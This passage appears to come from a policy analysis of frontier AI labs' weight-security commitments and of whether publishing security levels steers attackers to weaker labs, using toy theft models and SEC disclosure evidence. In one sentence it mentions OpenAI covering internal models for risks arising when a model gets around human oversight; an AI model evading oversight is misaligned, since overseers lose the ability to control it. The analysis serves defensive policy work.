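Google DeepMind's framework recommends security levels from roughly SL2 to roughly SL4 on RAND's scale. AI Lab Watch reports that the highest level applies when AI systems do almost all AI research without people, and that SL3 applies slightly before then. Google DeepMind says these recommendations are for the whole industry. In a passage that AI Lab Watch quotes, the company says that adopting them would protect society only if all relevant organisations did something similar, and that its own adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

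As in the three-lab example, one lab's visible security does little for the public if an equally good model is easy to steal from another lab. But if every lab waits for the others to improve, none will.

OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to prove that they are. Anthropic promises to match its competitors if it has strong evidence that all those with highly capable models can make a strong case that they have contained the risks. If a single competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to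 copy it, but will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

These conditions all require a lab to know how well its rivals protect themselves. Anthropic's promise to match competitors applies only "as far as we can tell". OpenAI's safety group considers any public evidence of the safeguards on other companies' models. According to AI Lab Watch, a company cannot simply choose to demonstrate its security level, so each will reasonably suspect the others of cutting corners. If so, Anthropic may never have the evidence that would oblige it to match them, even if every lab's security were good.

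| Lab | Standard it names | Attackers it excludes | Outside checks it promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3 for current models, with roughly SL4 as a recommendation for the industry | Under ASL-3, most state attackers and sophisticated insiders | Yearly check of procedures, review of some Risk Reports |
| OpenAI | Its own list of practices for High models, and stricter controls for Critical ones | None named | Security audits, with public summaries |
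| Google DeepMind | Recommended levels from SL2 to SL4 | None named, though each RAND level implies some | None, according to AI Lab Watch |

AI Lab Watch wrote its review before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, so Google DeepMind may have changed its framework since.

### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to a summary by the website TensorFeed, these companies must publish a framework showing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they secure their weights. They must also publish a report summarizing their risk assessment before releasing a model.

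According to that summary, a lab has to describe its security practices but would not necessarily have to state a security level or say which attackers could get through. It could probably comply with a general description like OpenAI's list for High models, from which an attacker would learn very little.

Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their legal compliance documents separate from their main safety policies. Anthropic says it will address laws such as California's SB 53 in dedicated compliance frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published one in May that covers SB 53 and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, and said that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

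OpenAI's new *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessments to models the company has released. In some cases it also covers models used only inside the company, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. The risk that a spy steals an unreleased model therefore seems to fall outside those assessments. The Preparedness Framework does cover that risk for models at the Critical level. OpenAI may have told nobody outside the company how it protects a capable model that is just below that level and is used internally for months before release.

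### Outsiders who grade the labs

*Closing the AI Security Gap* and AI Lab Watch both assess the labs' security from outside, mainly from documents that the labs publish. Their results differ because they grade different things. AI Lab Watch judged that OpenAI's policy commits it to about SL2, while *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimated that the leading companies' security in practice is about SL3. A company can do more than its policy requires, and AI Lab Watch warned that it can also do less.

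The practical estimate rests partly on comparing published measures with RAND's lists. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 describes a rule that computers run only approved software, which *Closing the AI Security Gap* counts as an SL4 measure. The report also describes limits on outbound traffic that Anthropic enforces through its network, whereas SL4 calls for limits built into the hardware. OpenAI appears to be taking similar steps but has published less about them. Publishing more can earn a lab more credit from graders, but it also exposes the lab to more criticism. For example, AI Lab Watch could criticise Anthropic's exclusion for insiders because Anthropic had written it down.

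Some of the most useful evidence comes from accidental disclosures. In March 2026 a badly configured publishing system revealed information about Anthropic's Mythos Preview model before the company announced it, and later that month Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. Neither incident involved model weights, and a lab that is careless with its website can still protect its servers well. *Closing the AI Security Gap* nevertheless took the series of lapses as a sign of weak basic security.

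AI Lab Watch also says that its views on the cost of strong security are impressions from conversations with security specialists. A grade from either source is therefore an informed interpretation of what the labs have said and what has leaked.

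## Whether publishing a security level harms rival labs

Outsiders can only estimate how secure each lab is. If a lab published its own level on RAND's scale, attackers might turn to rivals they now knew were less secure. Rivals that said nothing might look weak, and customers or governments might press them to improve. Publication might also change nothing, if a capable spy agency had already worked out which labs were easiest to steal from.

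### Three labs of unequal strength

Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time at lab A, 30% at lab B and 50% at lab C. As in the earlier example, a model is worth $100 million to the attacker, an attempt costs $10 million, and he makes one attempt. He knows the three success rates, but not which lab has which rate unless the labs publish their security levels.

| Who publishes | Theft from A | Theft from B | Theft from C | Theft from some lab | Attacker's expected profit |
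|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3.3% | 10% | 16.7% | 30% | $20m |
| Only A | 0% | 15% | 25% | 40% | $30m |
| All three | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | $40m |
| All three, and B and C then improve to 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | $0 |

If nobody publishes, the attacker picks a lab at random and succeeds 30% of the time, the average across the three labs. If only A publishes, he avoids it and picks between B and C. If all three publish, he goes to C.

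A's announcement therefore harms both its rivals. Once B publishes too, B is safer than it was when nobody published, and C is the only lab worse off. If a theft does the public $500 million of harm, as in the earlier example, the public's expected loss also rises, from $150 million when nobody publishes to $250 million when everybody does.

The last row shows the best case for publishing, in which B and C respond by matching A. The attacker then expects to gain $10 million from an attempt that costs $10 million, so he has no reason to attack. A smaller improvement may not be enough, because the attacker goes to the weakest lab when all the levels are public. Publishing therefore lowers the risk of theft only if every lab's risk ends up below the old average of 30%.

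Published levels are less useful to an attacker who tries one lab after another. If nobody publishes, he gets a model 68.5% of the time. If everybody publishes, he tries C, then B, and skips A because he would only break even there. He then gets a model 65% of the time. C's risk still rises from 40.5% to 50%, because he now always starts with C.

The attacker may also care more about the AI model's value than about how easy it is to steal. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), an economic model of AI and cybersecurity, the attacker chooses the target with the highest expected value, which may not be the weakest. If C's AI model were worth only $50 million to him, he would expect $25 million from attacking C and $30 million from attacking B, so publishing would lead him to attack B.

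RAND's levels are much coarser than these percentages. If A were at SL4 and both its rivals at SL3, the attacker would learn to avoid A, but not which rival is easier to attack. If all three were at SL3, which is roughly the published estimate for the leading labs, he would learn almost nothing about which to attack.

### Whether attackers use what companies publish

In 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed that publicly traded companies describe their cybersecurity in their annual reports. Many trade groups objected that this would make companies easier to attack. One commenter warned that attackers might pick out companies whose defences looked unsophisticated.

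In its final rule, the SEC (2023) agreed that extensive disclosure could help attackers, and it cut or narrowed several requirements.

| What the SEC first proposed that companies describe | What the final rule requires |
|---|---|
| Their programme for assessing cyber risks | A general account of their processes for managing material risks |
| What they do to prevent and detect incidents | Nothing specific |
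| Plans for keeping going and recovering after an incident | Nothing specific |
| Changes they made because of earlier incidents | Nothing specific |
| How they choose and oversee suppliers, including contract terms | Whether they have a process for overseeing suppliers' risks |
| Whether they use outside assessors or auditors | The same |

The SEC also refused to make companies name their outside assessors, since this might expose them further. It did not require numerical measures of cyber risk because nobody had suggested one that it considered suitable to require. This is close to the opposite of publishing a security level, because investors learn that a company has a process but not how strong an attacker it could stop.

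SEC commissioner Hester Peirce still voted against the rule. In *Harming Investors and Helping Hackers*, Peirce (2023) warned that it might give criminals "a roadmap on which companies to target and how to attack them". The SEC's cuts mainly address the danger of showing criminals how to attack. Gerding (2023), an SEC official, explained that the rule lets companies leave out technical details of an incident that could guide later attacks. But the SEC conceded that attackers might still use the disclosures to find companies with weak processes, and that a uniform format could make this easier. Publishing only an AI lab's security level would help attackers choose between labs much more than it would help them carry out an attack.

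Much of the opposition was to a different part of the rule, which requires companies to report an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Inside Cybersecurity quoted a bank lobbyist who said that no reasonable investor would want early disclosure "to malicious actors or a hostile nation-state". According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Landmark SEC Rule Requires Cybersecurity Risk and Incident Disclosures*, the Cybersecurity Coalition supported disclosure of how companies manage risk but objected to early reports of uncontained incidents. JD Supra's *The SEC Raises the Stakes* describes a few attackers who reported their own victims to the SEC for failing to file. An extortionist can use publicity this way, but a spy agency would rather its victim never found out about the attack.

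The SEC found no research showing that more detailed disclosure leads to more attacks. It cited a 2018 study by Li, No and Wang, which found no significant link between the specificity of a company's disclosures and whether it later had incidents. In a 2013 study by Wang, Kannan and Ulmer, disclosures that mentioned processes were less likely than vaguer ones to precede the announcement of a breach. That could be because companies that describe their processes tend to have better ones. The SEC added that both studies covered a period when companies had much more freedom in what they disclosed, so the results might not hold under a standard format that makes companies easy to compare.

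The clearest evidence that a disclosure can attract attackers comes from companies disclosing that they have something valuable. Ettredge, Guo and Li (2018), in *Trade secrets and cyber security breaches*, found that companies whose annual reports mentioned having trade secrets, without saying what they were, were more likely to suffer a breach afterwards. According to *Disclosing trade secrets increases risk of cyberattack, study finds* (Diepenbrock, 2018), a University of Kansas news article, the study covered 7,462 companies from 2007 to 2015 and 591 breaches at 318 of them, and mentioning trade secrets raised the probability of a breach by more than 30% on average.

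A 30% increase in breach risk would be modest in absolute terms. Across 39,992 company-years, there were about 15 breaches per 1,000 company-years. The American Accounting Association reports that about a third of the annual reports mentioned trade secrets. If a mention raises the risk by 30%, companies that mention them would have about 17 breaches a year per 1,000 companies, and the others about 13.

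Ettredge and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations in several ways, including by comparing each company with itself over time. But a company may start to mention trade secrets just when it acquires something worth stealing, and thieves may learn about it from the company's products or staff rather than from the disclosure. The effect was also strongest among younger companies with fewer employees, in less concentrated industries. Frontier AI is highly concentrated, and spy agencies already know that the leading labs have weights worth stealing. The finding therefore applies better to a small company that reveals an unexpectedly good model than to OpenAI publishing its security level.

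The SEC's evidence and the trade-secrets study cover only incidents that became public, so they would leave out any case where a state copied a company's files unnoticed.

### What silence gives away

A lab that publishes its security level also reveals something about the labs that don't. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to his product. Harbaugh and To (2005) describe the general result, which economists call unravelling and trace to Grossman and Milgrom, among others. Companies with good news should disclose it, and those with mediocre or even bad news should too, to keep people from assuming something worse.

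In the three-lab example, A publishes its 10%. The attacker then estimates that B and C average 40%. B's true figure is 30%, so B publishes it to avoid being judged at 40%. Only C is left, so the attacker knows C is at 50%. The attacker can now rank all three labs, even though nobody forced B or C to disclose anything.

Unravelling can fail because disclosure may be costly or because the company may have nothing to disclose, according to *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of Duke University lecture slides. In the example, where a theft costs a lab $20 million, A's risk of 3.3% when nobody publishes is an expected loss of about $0.7 million. If an outside assessment costs $1 million, A will not publish just to deter attackers. B would gain $3 million by publishing after A, but nothing by publishing if A stays silent. A would therefore have to publish first, even though it has the least to gain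 from deterring attackers, but it might do so anyway to win customers.

A lab might not publish a security level because it has never been assessed on RAND's scale, so an attacker cannot be sure that a lab without a published level has weak security. This gives a lab that suspects it would score badly a reason to avoid being assessed.

A strong reputation can also make disclosure unnecessary. Bond and Zeng (2018) mention research showing that the highest-rated restaurants do not display their hygiene grades, while restaurants a little below them do, to distinguish themselves from worse ones. A lab known for excellent security might stay silent for the same reason, which would make silence from weaker labs look less suspicious. Bond and Zeng themselves argue that silence can be safest when audiences want different things. A lab's customers want proof of strong security, but a spy agency may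 read the same proof as a sign of a valuable model.

People also infer bad news from silence less reliably than the theory assumes. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* reports a laboratory experiment in which players disclosed favourable information and withheld less favourable information. Recipients were not sceptical enough about silence unless they had repeated feedback. Customers and officials rarely find out how secure an AI lab was, so they may make the same mistake. An intelligence service that breaks into many organisations gets plenty of feedback. If the result carries over, a weak lab's silence could help spies choose it as a target without worrying its customers.

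In the SEC's debate, several commenters wanted companies without cybersecurity policies to have to say so. One argued that "investors should not be left to intuit the meaning of a company's silence". The SEC didn't require it, reasoning that if a company reports a material cyber risk and describes no process for managing it, investors can infer that it has none. Attackers can infer the same. Unravelling was still incomplete in 2022, when 73% of American companies discussed cybersecurity in their annual reports, though some of the others may have had no material risk to report.

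### Whether weaker labs would catch up

Publishing security levels helps the public only if it leads labs with weak security to improve it. A large customer might refuse to give its data to the weakest lab, engineers might prefer to work elsewhere, and a government might withhold contracts. No one has measured how strongly AI labs respond to such pressure.

The SEC expected some companies to spend more on security so that they would have something good to disclose, although it said this was not the rule's purpose. It also cited a 2011 study by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, which estimated that US state laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches reduced identity theft by 6.1%. Some of that reduction may have come from customers who learned of a breach and protected themselves, but customers can't protect themselves in the same way when a model is stolen.

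Companies may also respond by improving what they write. Peirce cited a study by Ashraf, who found that after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies' descriptions of cyber risk became less distinctive and closer to the wording of the guidance. *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?* (Adams and Moore, 2025) reports a similar result from Peng and Li, who found that companies disclosed more after an incident but found no evidence that the quality of the disclosure changed. Labs would find this harder to do if an outside assessor rated them on RAND's scale, because better wording would not raise a lab's level.

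Even if the weaker labs improve, attackers can act on the published levels at once, while rebuilding security takes time. Suppose the attacker makes one attempt a year, and B and C need a year to match A. The risk of theft is then 50% in the first year and zero afterwards. If nobody publishes and the risk stays at 30% a year, the chance of at least one theft is 51% over two years and 66% over three, so publishing breaks even after about two years. If B and C need two years to catch up, the chance of a theft in that time is 75%, and publishing takes four years to break even. This comparison favours publishing, because it assumes that labs never improve if nobody publishes.

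Publication could also lead labs to overspend on security, at least by their own standards, as in the earlier models of defenders who compete to divert an attacker. *Protecting shared information in networks* (de Witte, Frasca and colleagues, 2019) finds that organisations holding some of one another's confidential information overspend when the attacker deliberately picks his target and the organisations depend little on one another. Labs that keep their weights to themselves resemble this case. As before, the overspending matters less if the public bears most of the harm.

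### What a spy agency already knows

All of this assumes that the attacker learns something from the publication. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses a game in which the defender commits to a design and the attacker studies it before choosing where to strike. Kerckhoffs's rule likewise assumes that the attacker knows the system. If a state already knows the three labs' levels, it attacks C and the risk of theft is 50% whether or not they publish. Publishing then does no harm, and any improvement at C is a clear gain.

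In practice a lab can't be sure how much the attacker knows. Suppose there is a 90% chance that he already knows all three levels. The risk of theft when nobody publishes is then 48%:

0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 30% = 48%

Publishing raises it to 50%, so C has to improve by a little over two percentage points for the public to be better off. If there is no chance that the spy already knows, B and C both have to get below 30%. This reason for secrecy is weaker for labs that worry about more capable spies.

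Some of the studies that Adams and Moore review suggest that outsiders can learn a fair amount about a company's security without any disclosure. One team counted misconfigurations and malicious activity on companies' networks and used the counts to predict which companies would report an incident. Another found that companies with more open ports, where a network accepts outside connections, had more incidents involving botnets, networks of hijacked computers. But these studies looked at ordinary companies and at weaknesses on the edge of their networks. A lab protects its weights deeper inside its network, and outside scans can't reach those protections.

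Published levels would be most useful to attackers who can break into a lab but haven't studied the whole industry, such as a criminal syndicate or a state with a small intelligence service. Adams and Moore say that attackers shift towards companies whose industry, size and apparent technical sophistication make them look weaker. They mention this as background and do not measure how many attacks shift.

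### Ways of disclosing

Labs have more choices than publishing a level or saying nothing. The table applies six of them to the example. The third column gives the risk of theft if no lab improves, and the fourth gives the risk if lab C improves from 50% to B's 30%. Both columns assume that the attacker makes one attempt and knows nothing about the individual labs beyond what they disclose.

| Option | What the attacker learns | Risk if nobody improves | Risk if C matches B | Who can press C to improve |
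|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing | 30% | 23% | Its own staff |
| A level for each lab, without detail | The ranking | 50% | 30% | Anyone |
| A pass mark at B's level | Which labs fail | 50% | 23% | Anyone |
| One statement for the whole industry | The average | 30% | 23% | Mostly the other labs |
| Confidential audit | Nothing, unless it leaks | 30% | 23% | Governments and large customers |
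| An announcement that hidden measures exist | That failure may cost him something | 30%, or zero if it deters him | 23%, or zero | Its own staff |

Publishing a security level without details follows the SEC's approach of informing readers without helping attackers plan. The SEC also considered letting companies simply confirm that they follow best practice, but rejected the idea because no single set of practices is widely accepted. RAND's scale could give labs a shared standard, though its experts disagreed about what the upper levels require. Leaving out details doesn't stop attackers from turning to less secure labs, because they can still see how the labs rank.

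A pass mark works better than publishing the levels once every lab has passed, because the attacker can no longer tell A from the other two. If C fails in public, a pass mark does as badly as publishing the levels. The labs could avoid this by agreeing on the mark in advance and publishing results only after a deadline. Peirce criticised the SEC for leaving companies only months to prepare their disclosures. A pass mark also gives A no reason to stay above it, and A can undo the benefit at any time by announcing that it does better. A mark that only A can pass would be worse than publishing nothing, since the attacker would choose between B and C and succeed 40% of the time.

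If the industry publishes one statement for all the labs, such as an average, attackers can't tell that C is the weak one, but neither can its customers. With only three labs, someone who knows that A is at 10% and that the average is 30% can work out that the other two average 40%. Any honest disclosure can also attract attacks if it shows that security is worse than attackers believed. An attacker who believed that all three labs were at 8% would not have attacked, but would after seeing a published average of 30%.

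A confidential audit lets a government or a large customer put pressure on C without telling attackers anything. The main danger is a leak, since the auditor's file would contain C's actual weaknesses as well as its rank. If each of 20 readers has a 2% chance of working for a spy, as assumed earlier, there is a 33% chance that at least one does. Assuming a spy would pass the ranking to the attacker, the overall risk of theft is 37%, compared with 50% if the labs publish their security levels. The gap would be smaller if the leak also helped the attacker get into C. Outsiders also have to trust the auditor, because they cannot check the result.

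Labs can also announce that they use hidden measures without saying where. Suppose all three labs have traps that expose the attacker's hacking tool whenever an attack fails. If the labs' security levels are secret, he fails 70% of the time and expects a profit of $20 million before counting the loss of the tool, so the traps deter him if the tool is worth more than about $29 million. If the levels are public, he attacks C, where he fails only half the time and expects $40 million before that loss, so the traps deter him only if the tool is worth more than $80 million. Publishing levels therefore makes hidden measures less of a deterrent.

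Attackers have little reason to believe a lab's announcement that it has set traps, because a lab without traps could announce the same thing, just as anyone can get an alarm sticker. In the Tularosa experiment, a warning about deception had no significant effect without real decoys. A confidential auditor could confirm that the traps exist and publish only that fact.

### Who would pay for hidden protection

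Suppose C cuts the chance that an attack on it succeeds from 50% to 10%. As with lab A in the earlier example, doing this secretly is worth about $2.7 million to C and $67 million to the public, and doing it visibly is worth slightly more to C. But a visible improvement is worth only $50 million to the public, because the attacker would go to A or B instead. Left to itself, C would make the improvement visible, and it wouldn't pay more than a few million dollars for either kind.

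A and B have little reason to help pay for C's hidden security, because their own risks stay the same unless the attacker gives up altogether. He may be close to giving up, since C's secret improvement cuts his expected profit from $20 million to $6.7 million. A and B might also pay if they feared competition from a foreign company that had C's model. Customers will not pay extra for protection they can't see, and an insurer that covers only C's own loss has the same limited interest as C.

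Governments represent the people who bear most of the harm, and they could pay for hidden measures directly or require them in contracts. They would have to check that the measures exist, almost certainly through a confidential audit, because a lab that took the money would benefit more from spending it on security that attackers could see.

Labs have a stronger reason to pay jointly for detecting attacks. In *The Adversarial Discount*, each company spends too much on not being the most attractive target and too little on pooling warning signs with others, though all would benefit from the pooled information and none can produce it alone. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* describes Kunreuther and Heal's finding that one organisation's weak protection can raise its neighbours' risk. This applies to labs that use the same contractors, so A might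 gain by helping to pay for security at a supplier it shares with C.

Companies can share warnings without making them public. The SEC hoped that prompt public reports of incidents would alert other companies in the same industry, but they also alert attackers. A 2022 American law sets up more private reporting for critical infrastructure such as power and water. Once the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, has written the detailed rules, companies will have to report serious incidents to it within 72 hours, and it can pass on what others need to defend themselves. A similar arrangement for AI labs could warn B about the tools an intruder had used at A, without telling anyone else that A had caught him.
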